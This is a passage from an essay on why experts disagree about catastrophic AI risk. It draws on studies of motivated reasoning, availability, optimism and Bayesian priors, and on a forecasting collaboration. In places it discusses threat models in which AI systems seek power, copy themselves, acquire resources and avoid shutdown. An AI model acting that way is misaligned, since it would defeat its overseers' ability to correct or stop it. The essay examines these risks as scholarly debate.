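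| Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans (United States) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| The same statement (Canada) | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Canada) | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |

In Canada, the three groups had almost the same confidence in animal tests in general, but they differed when a test had found cancer, a result unwelcome to the chemical's manufacturer. In the American survey, industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others in animal tests in general, but less confident in those that found cancer. Kunda's account predicts this pattern, because it holds that people apply a stricter standard to evidence they don't want.

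Slovic and colleagues also gave the Canadian toxicologists the results of four animal studies of one chemical and asked how strongly each suggested that the chemical causes cancer. Only eight people agreed with an official panel on all four. Their answers were related to views that had no bearing on the data, such as how dangerous they thought nuclear power was. Evidence about the long-run effects of AI is much less clear than a count of tumours in rats, so interpreting it probably depends even more on personal judgement.

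However, the gap in Canada was smaller than in the United States, and with only 37 to 60 people in each group, a gap of that size could fairly often arise by chance. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, also found that those in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those at universities. But Slovic and colleagues warn that the groups differ in more than their employers. Toxicologists in industry did more product testing and had more experience of working with humans, which might justify their doubts about studies on rats. People who already think chemicals are safe may also be more willing to work for a chemical company.

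In the sample of influential AI papers that Birhane and colleagues read, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55% in ten years. If company researchers turned out to be less worried about AI than university researchers, this could be because of their salaries, because of what they had learned on the job, or because worried researchers had turned down company jobs.

### The rewards for fear

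Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and now teaches AI and invests in AI companies, thinks incentives do more to encourage warnings about AI than to discourage them. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, he argued that some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction because they gain from it.

According to Ng, some of the gain from warning about AI's dangers is commercial. Companies that train large models have urged governments to place heavy burdens on their competitors, including those that release models for anyone to use. Some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, on the reasoning that technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be valuable. A company can also present itself as the safe alternative to reckless rivals. Complicated rules would create a business in helping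 others comply, and Ng accused a prominent supporter of SB 1047, a proposed Californian law, of having this conflict of interest.

Individuals gain attention by warning about AI, and a politician can pose as the only legislator who takes the threat seriously. Ng says he has watched people make mild statements, receive praise for them and become more alarmist over time. Once they have said something in public, they feel bound to stay consistent with it.

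The second half of Ng's argument is more persuasive than the first, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. People who become more alarmed because they are praised for it and want to stay consistent would believe what they say, just as Kunda's coffee drinkers did. But the same process can lead researchers to dismiss the risks, since one who tells a conference that fears of AI are silly also gets applause and has to stay consistent afterwards.

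Ng's question also assumes that the dangers are unrealistic. If they are real, people may be warning about them because they have noticed them. Those who explain LeCun's confidence by his career assume that the dangers are real. Kehoe was wrong about leaded petrol because lead harms children, and he would have been wrong even if nobody had paid him.

Ng acknowledges in his letter that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also says he strongly supports the AI community and open-source software, both of which strict safety laws could harm.

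### Speaking against one's interest

Many of the people with the largest financial stakes in AI are worried about it, which counts against the idea that money makes people play down the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Below the level of company heads, the effect of money looks small at most, since people in industry were only slightly more likely than academics to tell Field that others overstate catastrophic risks.

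Ng's argument easily explains the executives, but it also implies that large companies should welcome safety laws that burden smaller rivals, and they have not always done so. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI, which a rich company could have coped with better than a poor one. A year later OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although it applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. They may have wanted a reputation for caution without the legal duties, or they may have thought it was a bad law.

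The incentives Ng describes are also weak when researchers answer surveys by AI Impacts, which does not publish their names. Giving a high probability of extinction therefore brings them no investors, interviews or influence over the law, yet about half of them put the chance at 10% or more.

People who stand to lose something by speaking provide a better test. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares.

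Some doubters have also argued against their own interests. Ben Garfinkel worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which did much to make AI risk a subject of research. From 2018 he argued publicly that the classic arguments for an AI catastrophe were weaker than many of his colleagues assumed, though he still thought the subject deserved study.

LeCun is harder to classify. For years he said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, even though his employer, Meta, was spending billions of dollars on them. He doesn't seem to have changed his opinion, but it now suits his own interests because he runs a company that is developing an alternative.

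A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the person giving it loses money by speaking. Suppose that 60% of people who sincerely fear AI would say so if it cost them nothing, and that 20% of people who only want attention would say the same. A sincere person is then three times as likely to give a warning as an attention-seeker. Now suppose that speaking up would cost them most of their savings, and that only 30% of the sincere people and 1% of the attention-seekers would still do it, so that a sincere person is 30 times as likely to give a warning. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning makes Kokotajlo's refusal better evidence of what he believes than an executive's signature is. It is not evidence that he is right, because people have made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

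### Changes of mind

When someone changes their mind about the consequences of AI, their education stays the same and their temperament largely does too, so whatever changed just before the shift is a plausible cause. The AI researcher David Krueger described his own shift in *Facing AI extinction*, published in *New Scientist* in April 2023. He wrote that before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying about it.

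After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking "what if we succeed at replicating human intelligence?" and worked on narrower problems such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their fears as science fiction, though in Krueger's experience many of those researchers did not know the arguments.

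If Krueger is right, the field was calm partly because people relied on one another, as the doctoral students and professors did in the interviews. A newcomer who sees a thousand unworried experts may assume that each has examined the danger, when most have taken their view from each other. But Krueger disagrees with the people he is describing, and a more charitable explanation is that they had good reason to work on problems that might be solved within a career. In 2005, after Simon's predictions had missed their deadlines, that was a sensible choice, and it became a bad reason for ignoring the larger question only when progress sped up.

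Bengio encountered arguments about the risks of AI years before he accepted them, through reading and through worried students. He has said that he looked away from them, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. Since he was a university professor, this fits the idea that identity can matter as much as money. He is describing his motives from memory, though, and may judge them too harshly if he regrets his earlier view. ChatGPT changed his mind about the risks in early 2023, because he had expected machines with human-level abilities to be decades or even centuries away.

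Hinton changed his mind at about the same time. He had expected such machines to take 30 to 50 years or longer, but he came to think that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of a model can each learn something different and share it at once. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers without considering how this would affect the company. By his own account he had become worried while Google was still paying him, so his salary had not kept him from worrying, though it had made him more careful about saying so. He was 75 and already famous, which made leaving easier for him than for a young engineer.

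For both men, the new evidence was mainly about capability, the first of the four steps. They already knew why a machine smarter than people might be dangerous, but the danger mattered more to them once they expected to see such a machine. LeCun saw the same language models but did not think they brought human-level AI much closer, so he had no such reason to change his mind about the danger.

Others have become less worried. In 2021 Alexander Turner published theorems showing that ideal agents tend to seek power for a wide range of goals, and safety researchers often cited them in support of their fears. By 2024 he was arguing that the theorems are of little use for understanding systems trained the way today's are, and that several common arguments for an AI catastrophe are mistaken. Ambition is an unlikely motive, since he was making his own best-known result less important. He remained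 concerned about what might happen if people build AI agents and give them large projects.

A few well-known converts can't show whether informed people generally become more or less worried about AI. Newspapers are keen to interview a pioneer who has come to fear his own invention, but someone who gradually stops worrying usually starts working on something else, and hardly anybody hears about it.

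## Imagining and feeling distant dangers

Long before the idea frightened them, Hinton and Bengio knew why a machine smarter than people might be dangerous. People often accept an argument but go on feeling and behaving as if they had never heard it, like a smoker who knows the statistics on lung cancer. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested several reasons for this. Most could make people worry too little about a remote danger, but some can also make them worry too much.

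### Nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke divided failed predictions into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have all the facts they need but refuse to accept the conclusion. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from what they know but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

Clarke's chapter on nerve, reprinted online as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), discusses the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed that the rocket would accelerate so slowly that it would waste most of its fuel fighting gravity near the ground. Rocket pioneers had published better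 assumptions years before.

The next chapter, reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), illustrates failures of imagination with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Astronomers later did so by splitting starlight with a spectroscope. Clarke also counted Rutherford's error as a failure of imagination, because nobody had yet discovered fission. In a later article about life in 2001, Clarke told of a chief engineer at the British Post Office who saw no use for the telephone in Britain because the country had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer understood what the device did but couldn't picture how it would change business and social life.

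Clarke treated failures of nerve as a kind of cowardice, which seems unfair to Campbell, who made a bad assumption and didn't check it. Clarke's most important example is also doubtful. After 1945, American and Soviet engineers could both work out that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb to another continent would weigh about 200 tons. The Americans largely dropped the idea for almost five years, while the Soviets built the rocket. Clarke called the American decision the greatest failure of nerve in history. But he also wrote that by the time the Soviet rocket was ready, bombs had become so much lighter that the military no longer needed a rocket that big. The Soviets used it to get to space first, but neither side had been deciding about space travel.

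If someone believes that AI will soon surpass people and that nobody can control it, but gives the matter no further thought, they might be showing a failure of nerve. LeCun disputes those premises, so that description doesn't fit him.

### Making more than people can picture

The philosopher Günther Anders, a German Jew who fled the Nazis, blamed the problem on the limits of human feeling rather than a lack of courage. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he argued that people's power to make and destroy things had outgrown their ability to imagine or feel the results. They have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city, because "a city full of dead people remains a mere word to us". He also wrote that people who try to feel an adequate fear of the bomb find that they can't, and return to ordinary life irritated, ashamed or relieved.

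Anders also blamed the division of labour. Each person who works on a bomb sees only their own task and does it conscientiously, and nobody pictures the whole. The computer scientists who assumed that an adviser or an ethics board was checking for harm were in a similar position.

Anders called the difference between what people can make and what they can imagine the "Promethean gap", and he held that nobody is immune to it. In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Dawsey (2026) makes the Marxist objection that Anders blames human nature and machines for what capitalism does. A limit that everyone shares also can't explain why Anders was terrified of the bomb and most of his neighbours were not, unless people differ in how far their imagination stretches. Anders hoped they could stretch it with practice, though he admitted he didn't know whether this was possible.

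### What comes easily to mind

Anders offered no measurements, but psychologists have since tested related ideas. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment they played people lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

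Judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind usually works, because common things are easier to remember. It is less reliable for events that have never happened, because people must rely on what they can imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who read about headaches and muscle aches.

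AI catastrophe is hard to picture. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, recalls that nuclear war made him think of charred cities and a pandemic made him think of body bags. AI risk made him think only of tiny robots, which he wasn't good at imagining. The arguments had convinced him, but he didn't feel worried.

Fiction can help people imagine a distant danger. In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change freezes New York within days, far faster than it could in reality. When Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after the film's release, about half of those who had seen it said it had made them more worried about global warming. A detailed story about an AI takeover could have the same effect, even though each added detail makes the story less probable. But a danger that people know from films is also easy to laugh at.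 When someone first told Carlsmith about AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*.

News probably also makes disasters easier to imagine. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by about 2.3%. Clicks measure interest rather than belief, but Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2001) found that people also have more confidence in studies that report a health risk than in studies that report none.

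Availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, can push a person's estimate of AI's dangers in either direction. A safety researcher who works on takeover scenarios all day can easily think of one, while an engineer who corrects a chatbot's silly mistakes all day can more easily think of those mistakes.

### Unrealistic optimism

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that people expect better luck than others. He asked 258 American students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were 58% less likely than their classmates to develop a drinking problem and 44% more likely to own a home. They couldn't all have had better-than-average chances, so Weinstein concluded that they were unrealistically optimistic.

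Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that unbiased people could give the same answers. Suppose that 5% of people will get a disease and that everyone somehow knows whether they will. They compare their chances with the average on a scale from −3 to +3. Of every 100 people, the 95 who will stay healthy answer −1, because their chance of zero is only slightly below 5%. The other five are certain to get the disease, which is 20 times the average chance, but they can't answer higher than +3. The average answer is:

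(95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8

A researcher would call this group optimistic, although every answer is as accurate as the scale allows.

This problem makes people appear to think that rare events, good or bad, are more likely to happen to others. Real optimists would think that rare good events are more likely to happen to them. A table in a *Correction* (2017) to a later study gives people's ratings of their own chances, where zero means the same as other people's. The rating was 1.28 for owning a home, which people thought was common, but −0.45 for living past 90, which they thought was rare. This pattern fits Harris and Hahn's explanation better than wishful thinking does.

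*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five experiments that avoided these statistical problems and found no optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. People may still be too optimistic by other measures. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* distinguishes optimism relative to other people from optimism relative to an objective standard, such as the true odds of winning a lottery. Harris and Hahn's criticism is about the first kind.

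Even if Weinstein was right, his result would not explain much of the doubt about an AI catastrophe. His students thought misfortunes would happen to their classmates rather than to themselves, but human extinction would kill everyone.

### Insensitivity to scale

Anders's remark about the bombed city implies that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. William Desvousges and colleagues tested something similar in the early 1990s by asking Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Three groups read about different numbers of birds:

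| Birds saved each year | Average amount people would pay |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

When the number of birds was a hundred times larger, the average amount people would pay rose by only 10%. Critics replied that the survey had also told people what share of all the birds was at stake, and that this share was only about 2% even for the largest number. Many other surveys have found that people will pay more to prevent more harm, though often not in proportion.

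In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone was greater than the difference between peace and losing 80%. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued in a similar case that the step to extinction is far worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing.

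This result does not clearly show a failure to feel large numbers. The first 80% of deaths outnumber the last 20% four to one, so people who count only those now alive gave the sensible answer. More people agreed with Parfit when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences. So part of the disagreement over AI may be about whether future generations count, and better imagination alone would not settle that.

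Feelings can also respond too little to probability, and then people fear unlikely harms too much. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in 2001 that people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Someone who reacts to extinction this way may be almost as frightened by a one-in-a-million chance of it as by a one-in-ten chance.

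### Making a risk feel close

Psychologists call an event distant if it is far away in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or seems unlikely. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. An AI catastrophe is distant in most of these ways for people who doubt it will happen.

The evidence for this theory is weaker than it once looked. A 2015 review that pooled results from more than a hundred papers found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstract thinking. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues, including Harris, re-analysed those results and corrected for the fact that journals are more likely to publish positive findings. They concluded that the review had substantially overestimated both the effect and the evidence for it.

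*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reported two large experiments on whether AI can make a remote risk feel close. American participants answered questions about their lives, and a language model used the answers to write the opening of a story about them. They continued the story for six or seven minutes while the model suggested phrases they could accept or ignore. In the stories for the first experiment, which had 1,007 participants, they faced a 14-month wait to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In those for the second, which had 894, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their day.

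The researchers compared these people with two other groups. One read a ready-made story on the same topic, and the other used the same writing tool for an unrelated story, such as one about meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Effect of writing the personalised story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
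| Felt closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.36 would move an average person in the comparison group to about the 64th percentile. The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts but changed people's policy views much more for satellites than for science funding.

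People who already knew something about science funding hardly changed their attitudes, even though the risk felt somewhat closer to them. For satellites, even the better-informed changed their views. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer opinions on science funding because it had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The AI experts at the Harvard debate also changed their views less than the newcomers did, perhaps for the same reason. If so, making AI risk vivid would do little to reduce disagreement among people who have argued about it for years.

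The experiments did not test AI catastrophe. The researchers asked for people's views immediately after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effects last. Some participants found the satellite story too extreme to believe, and more might react that way to a story about extinction. The same tool could also make an invented danger feel personal, as the researchers acknowledge, so how close a risk feels is poor evidence of how large it is.

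### Worrying now about later worry

In his essay, Carlsmith describes people who expect AI to become much more capable and would be frightened if they saw it happen, but feel calm today. He argues that if they can predict this fear, and trust it, they should already be more worried. His reasoning depends on the rule that a person's probability estimate now should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

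In Carlsmith's example, someone in 2023 gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, a future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate in 2023 should therefore be:

(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%

However, the frightening case is hard to feel from a distance. If the same person guesses that they would put the probability at only 20% after seeing a scary-smart GPT-6, their estimate comes to 18%. They expect the same machine in both calculations, but in the second they underestimate their reaction to it.

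Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the dangerous kind of system by then at 65%. Together these estimates imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed. He realised that he would then be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest, and soon more than doubled his overall estimate.

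The rule also limits how much more worried people can expect to become. Nobody should think there is more than a one in x chance that their estimate will ever grow x times larger. Someone at 1% can't consistently think they will probably reach 2%. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, which would require him to be at least 99.99% sure that no evidence would ever bring him to 0.2%. He later called even that figure too generous. But he also doubts that anyone can estimate AI risk sensibly, and someone who gives no estimate can't break the rule.

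Several readers of the essay replied that people can reasonably expect to change their minds in a particular direction. Carlsmith agrees, and gives an example from Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive. A skeptic who expects powerful AI but thinks it is probably safe may likewise expect to become more worried for a while. But the example allows only a small rise. A passenger whose estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when there is no sign has either learned something else or was wrong before.

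It is harder to decide whether the later fear deserves trust. People who fear flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they board, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith accepts this, but he trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more evidence. He calls this a judgement call. A skeptic can answer that a very capable machine would frighten people mainly by making catastrophe easy to picture, while giving them little evidence about whether anyone can control such machines. Some people may also become too calm as they get used to machines that would have alarmed them a few years earlier.

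OpenAI began releasing a GPT-6 model in September 2026, so people who wrote down in 2023 how such a model would affect their estimates can now check whether they were right. One reader of the essay tried this over a shorter period in *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, listing predictions for the next year or so and how the reader's views should change if they proved wrong.

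## Starting assumptions and trust in long arguments

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to estimate the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and to say how particular events before 2030 would change their estimates. Eleven considered a catastrophe a serious possibility and the other eleven considered it very unlikely. After eight weeks of trying to find out why they differed, they disagreed almost as much as at the start.

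### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and then in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the Institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The Institute found them with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent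 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptical group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

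The project counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as a catastrophe, but this strict definition doesn't explain the gap either. When the Institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. A survey at the end gave evidence against one that some readers of the tournament's results had suspected, which was that the groups had not engaged with each other enough to understand each other's arguments. Each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Concerned participants knew that skeptics think it would be very hard to kill everyone, and skeptics knew that the concerned group expects competition to make AI developers careless.

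A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the skeptics' description of the concerned view left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Someone who starts from that claim expects disaster unless people prevent it. The skeptics may therefore have understood the separate arguments better than the assumption behind them.

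### Questions that 2030 will answer

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different events in the next few years. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of a catastrophe if it was yes.

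The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the outside world. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%.

The Institute worked out how much the answer would narrow the disagreement between each skeptic and each concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking were a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

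| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe at the start | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between Blake and Yael will grow from about 23 percentage points to 30 if evaluators find the abilities, and shrink to 19 if they don't. Both think the abilities will probably not appear, so on average they can expect the gap to shrink by about 1.2 points, or 5%. If it does shrink, it will be mostly because Yael becomes calmer, since Blake will hardly move.

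The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of evidence the skeptics asked for. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments about dangerous AI but said real demonstrations would worry them. The attack doesn't settle this question by itself, because an evaluator would still have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

No question did better, possibly because the participants missed a good one or because 2030 is a long way from 2100. By the rule in Carlsmith's essay, someone whose estimate is 0.1% also can't consistently give more than a one in ten chance that it will reach 1%, so nobody should expect news from the next few years to move the skeptics far.

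Some often-debated subjects made almost no difference to the estimates. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if AI helped push American economic growth above 4% a year, or if governments required companies to test AI models before release.

Participants also disagreed about what a given event would mean. One longer-range question was whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group's median estimate was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said that such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought that only very powerful AI could produce so much growth, and that such AI would be dangerous. Others thought people could get that much useful work out of AI only if they had it under control, so growth figures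 would not settle an argument between the two views.

These answers are rough. Concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more careful version of the question, their median estimate was 17%. Several also changed their estimates because of new policies, although as a group they had said that policies would not affect their estimates much.

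### How the same evidence leaves people apart

Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, because they started from different priors. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Bayes's rule, which combines a prior with evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

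Suppose a test of an AI system gives a worrying result that is ten times as likely if AI is a danger to humanity as it is if AI is safe. A concerned person who thinks the chance of danger is 25% has odds of 1 to 3. The result raises those odds to 10 to 3, or about 77%. A skeptic who thinks the chance is 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or about 1%.

Both have multiplied their odds by ten, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. The concerned person now thinks a catastrophe is probable, and the skeptic still thinks it very unlikely. The table shows the effect of more evidence of the same strength, as long as each piece is independent of the others.

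| Pieces of evidence | Person who starts at 25% | Person who starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 77% | 1% |
| 2 | 97% | 9% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 91% |

With enough evidence, starting assumptions stop mattering. Eight weeks of discussion could not provide nearly enough, because the participants mainly exchanged arguments about events that had not happened. Two people who had already read most of those arguments would have little reason to change their minds.

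The skeptics' answers to the question about METR match the example. Their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but the concerned group's median would stay at 25%. Some in the concerned group would be more worried because powerful AI would be arriving sooner, and others less worried because the discovery would show that testing works and might prompt governments to act. The two groups therefore started from different estimates and also interpreted the evidence differently.

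They also trusted different people. The Institute asked participants how their own estimates would change if at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The median estimate among concerned participants would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. The skeptics cared much more about whether superforecasters became more worried. Their median estimate would be 1% if superforecasters did and 0.02% if they didn't.

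Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign that good new evidence had appeared. This is a sensible way to use other people's opinions, but a group can then ignore evidence for a long time if only the other group's experts find it convincing. Motivated reasoning could produce the same pattern.

### Similar fears on different dates

The groups were much closer about the distant future, which supports Rosenberg and colleagues' third explanation, that the two sides expected AI to develop differently in the long run. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 someone would build AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

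The Institute also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When severe harm first occurs | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

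The figures don't add up exactly because they are separate medians. The totals of 40% and 30% are close, but the concerned group expected nearly all the danger this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen. Skeptics could expect powerful AI by 2100 and still give such a late date because they doubted that mental ability would quickly bring control of the physical world. Robots might remain clumsy, and many awkward tasks might still require people, as happened with self-driving cars. The median skeptic also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

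If the skeptics are right about the delay, people will have several centuries to notice problems and correct them. The disagreement about risk is therefore partly about how much time there will be.

The agreement over a thousand years may be weaker than it looks, because the category of severe harm is so broad that two people can give the same number while thinking of very different events. The concerned group gave a median 12% chance that AI will deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, the outcome it fears most, while the skeptics gave 0.02%. Nobody has a record of forecasting accurately over centuries, and many participants said they had little confidence in their own figures.

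Many of the skeptics still worried about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. Such a skeptic could support the same precautions as a concerned participant whose estimate of the risk is many times higher.

### Choosing a comparison

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation was that the groups saw the world differently in ways that went beyond AI, including how they used the past.

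Kahneman illustrated two ways of forecasting with an experience of his own. In the 1970s he and some colleagues in Israel were writing a school textbook about judgement and decision-making. They each guessed how long it would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the group's expert on school curricula how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from the details of their own plan. The expert's figures gave them the outside view, which starts from how often similar things have happened. The expert already knew those figures when he made his own guess, but it was as hopeful as everyone else's.

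The right comparison for a textbook is other textbooks, but it is much less obvious what to compare AI with. The skeptics tended to start by observing that the world usually changes slowly. New technologies take decades to spread, people adapt to them, and predictions of collapse, such as those about the year-2000 bug, usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species appeared. On most continents, many large mammals died out after humans arrived, usually without anyone intending it.

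Both of these are outside views, so telling people to take the outside view can't settle the argument. Each comparison also has faults. Developers choose AI systems for their usefulness to people and discard those that don't work, whereas humans weren't designed to be useful to mammoths. Many species have also survived alongside humans. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out, and Blake remarked that nobody tries to hunt down every last cockroach. The other comparison relies on humanity's long record of surviving its inventions, but that record includes no machines more intelligent than people, so it may be a poor guide to what such machines would do.

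A person who is unsure which comparison is better can use both. Suppose someone thinks the history of slow change implies a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe and the history of species implies 30%. If they give the species comparison a weight of only 10%, their estimate is:

(0.9 × 0.01%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 3%

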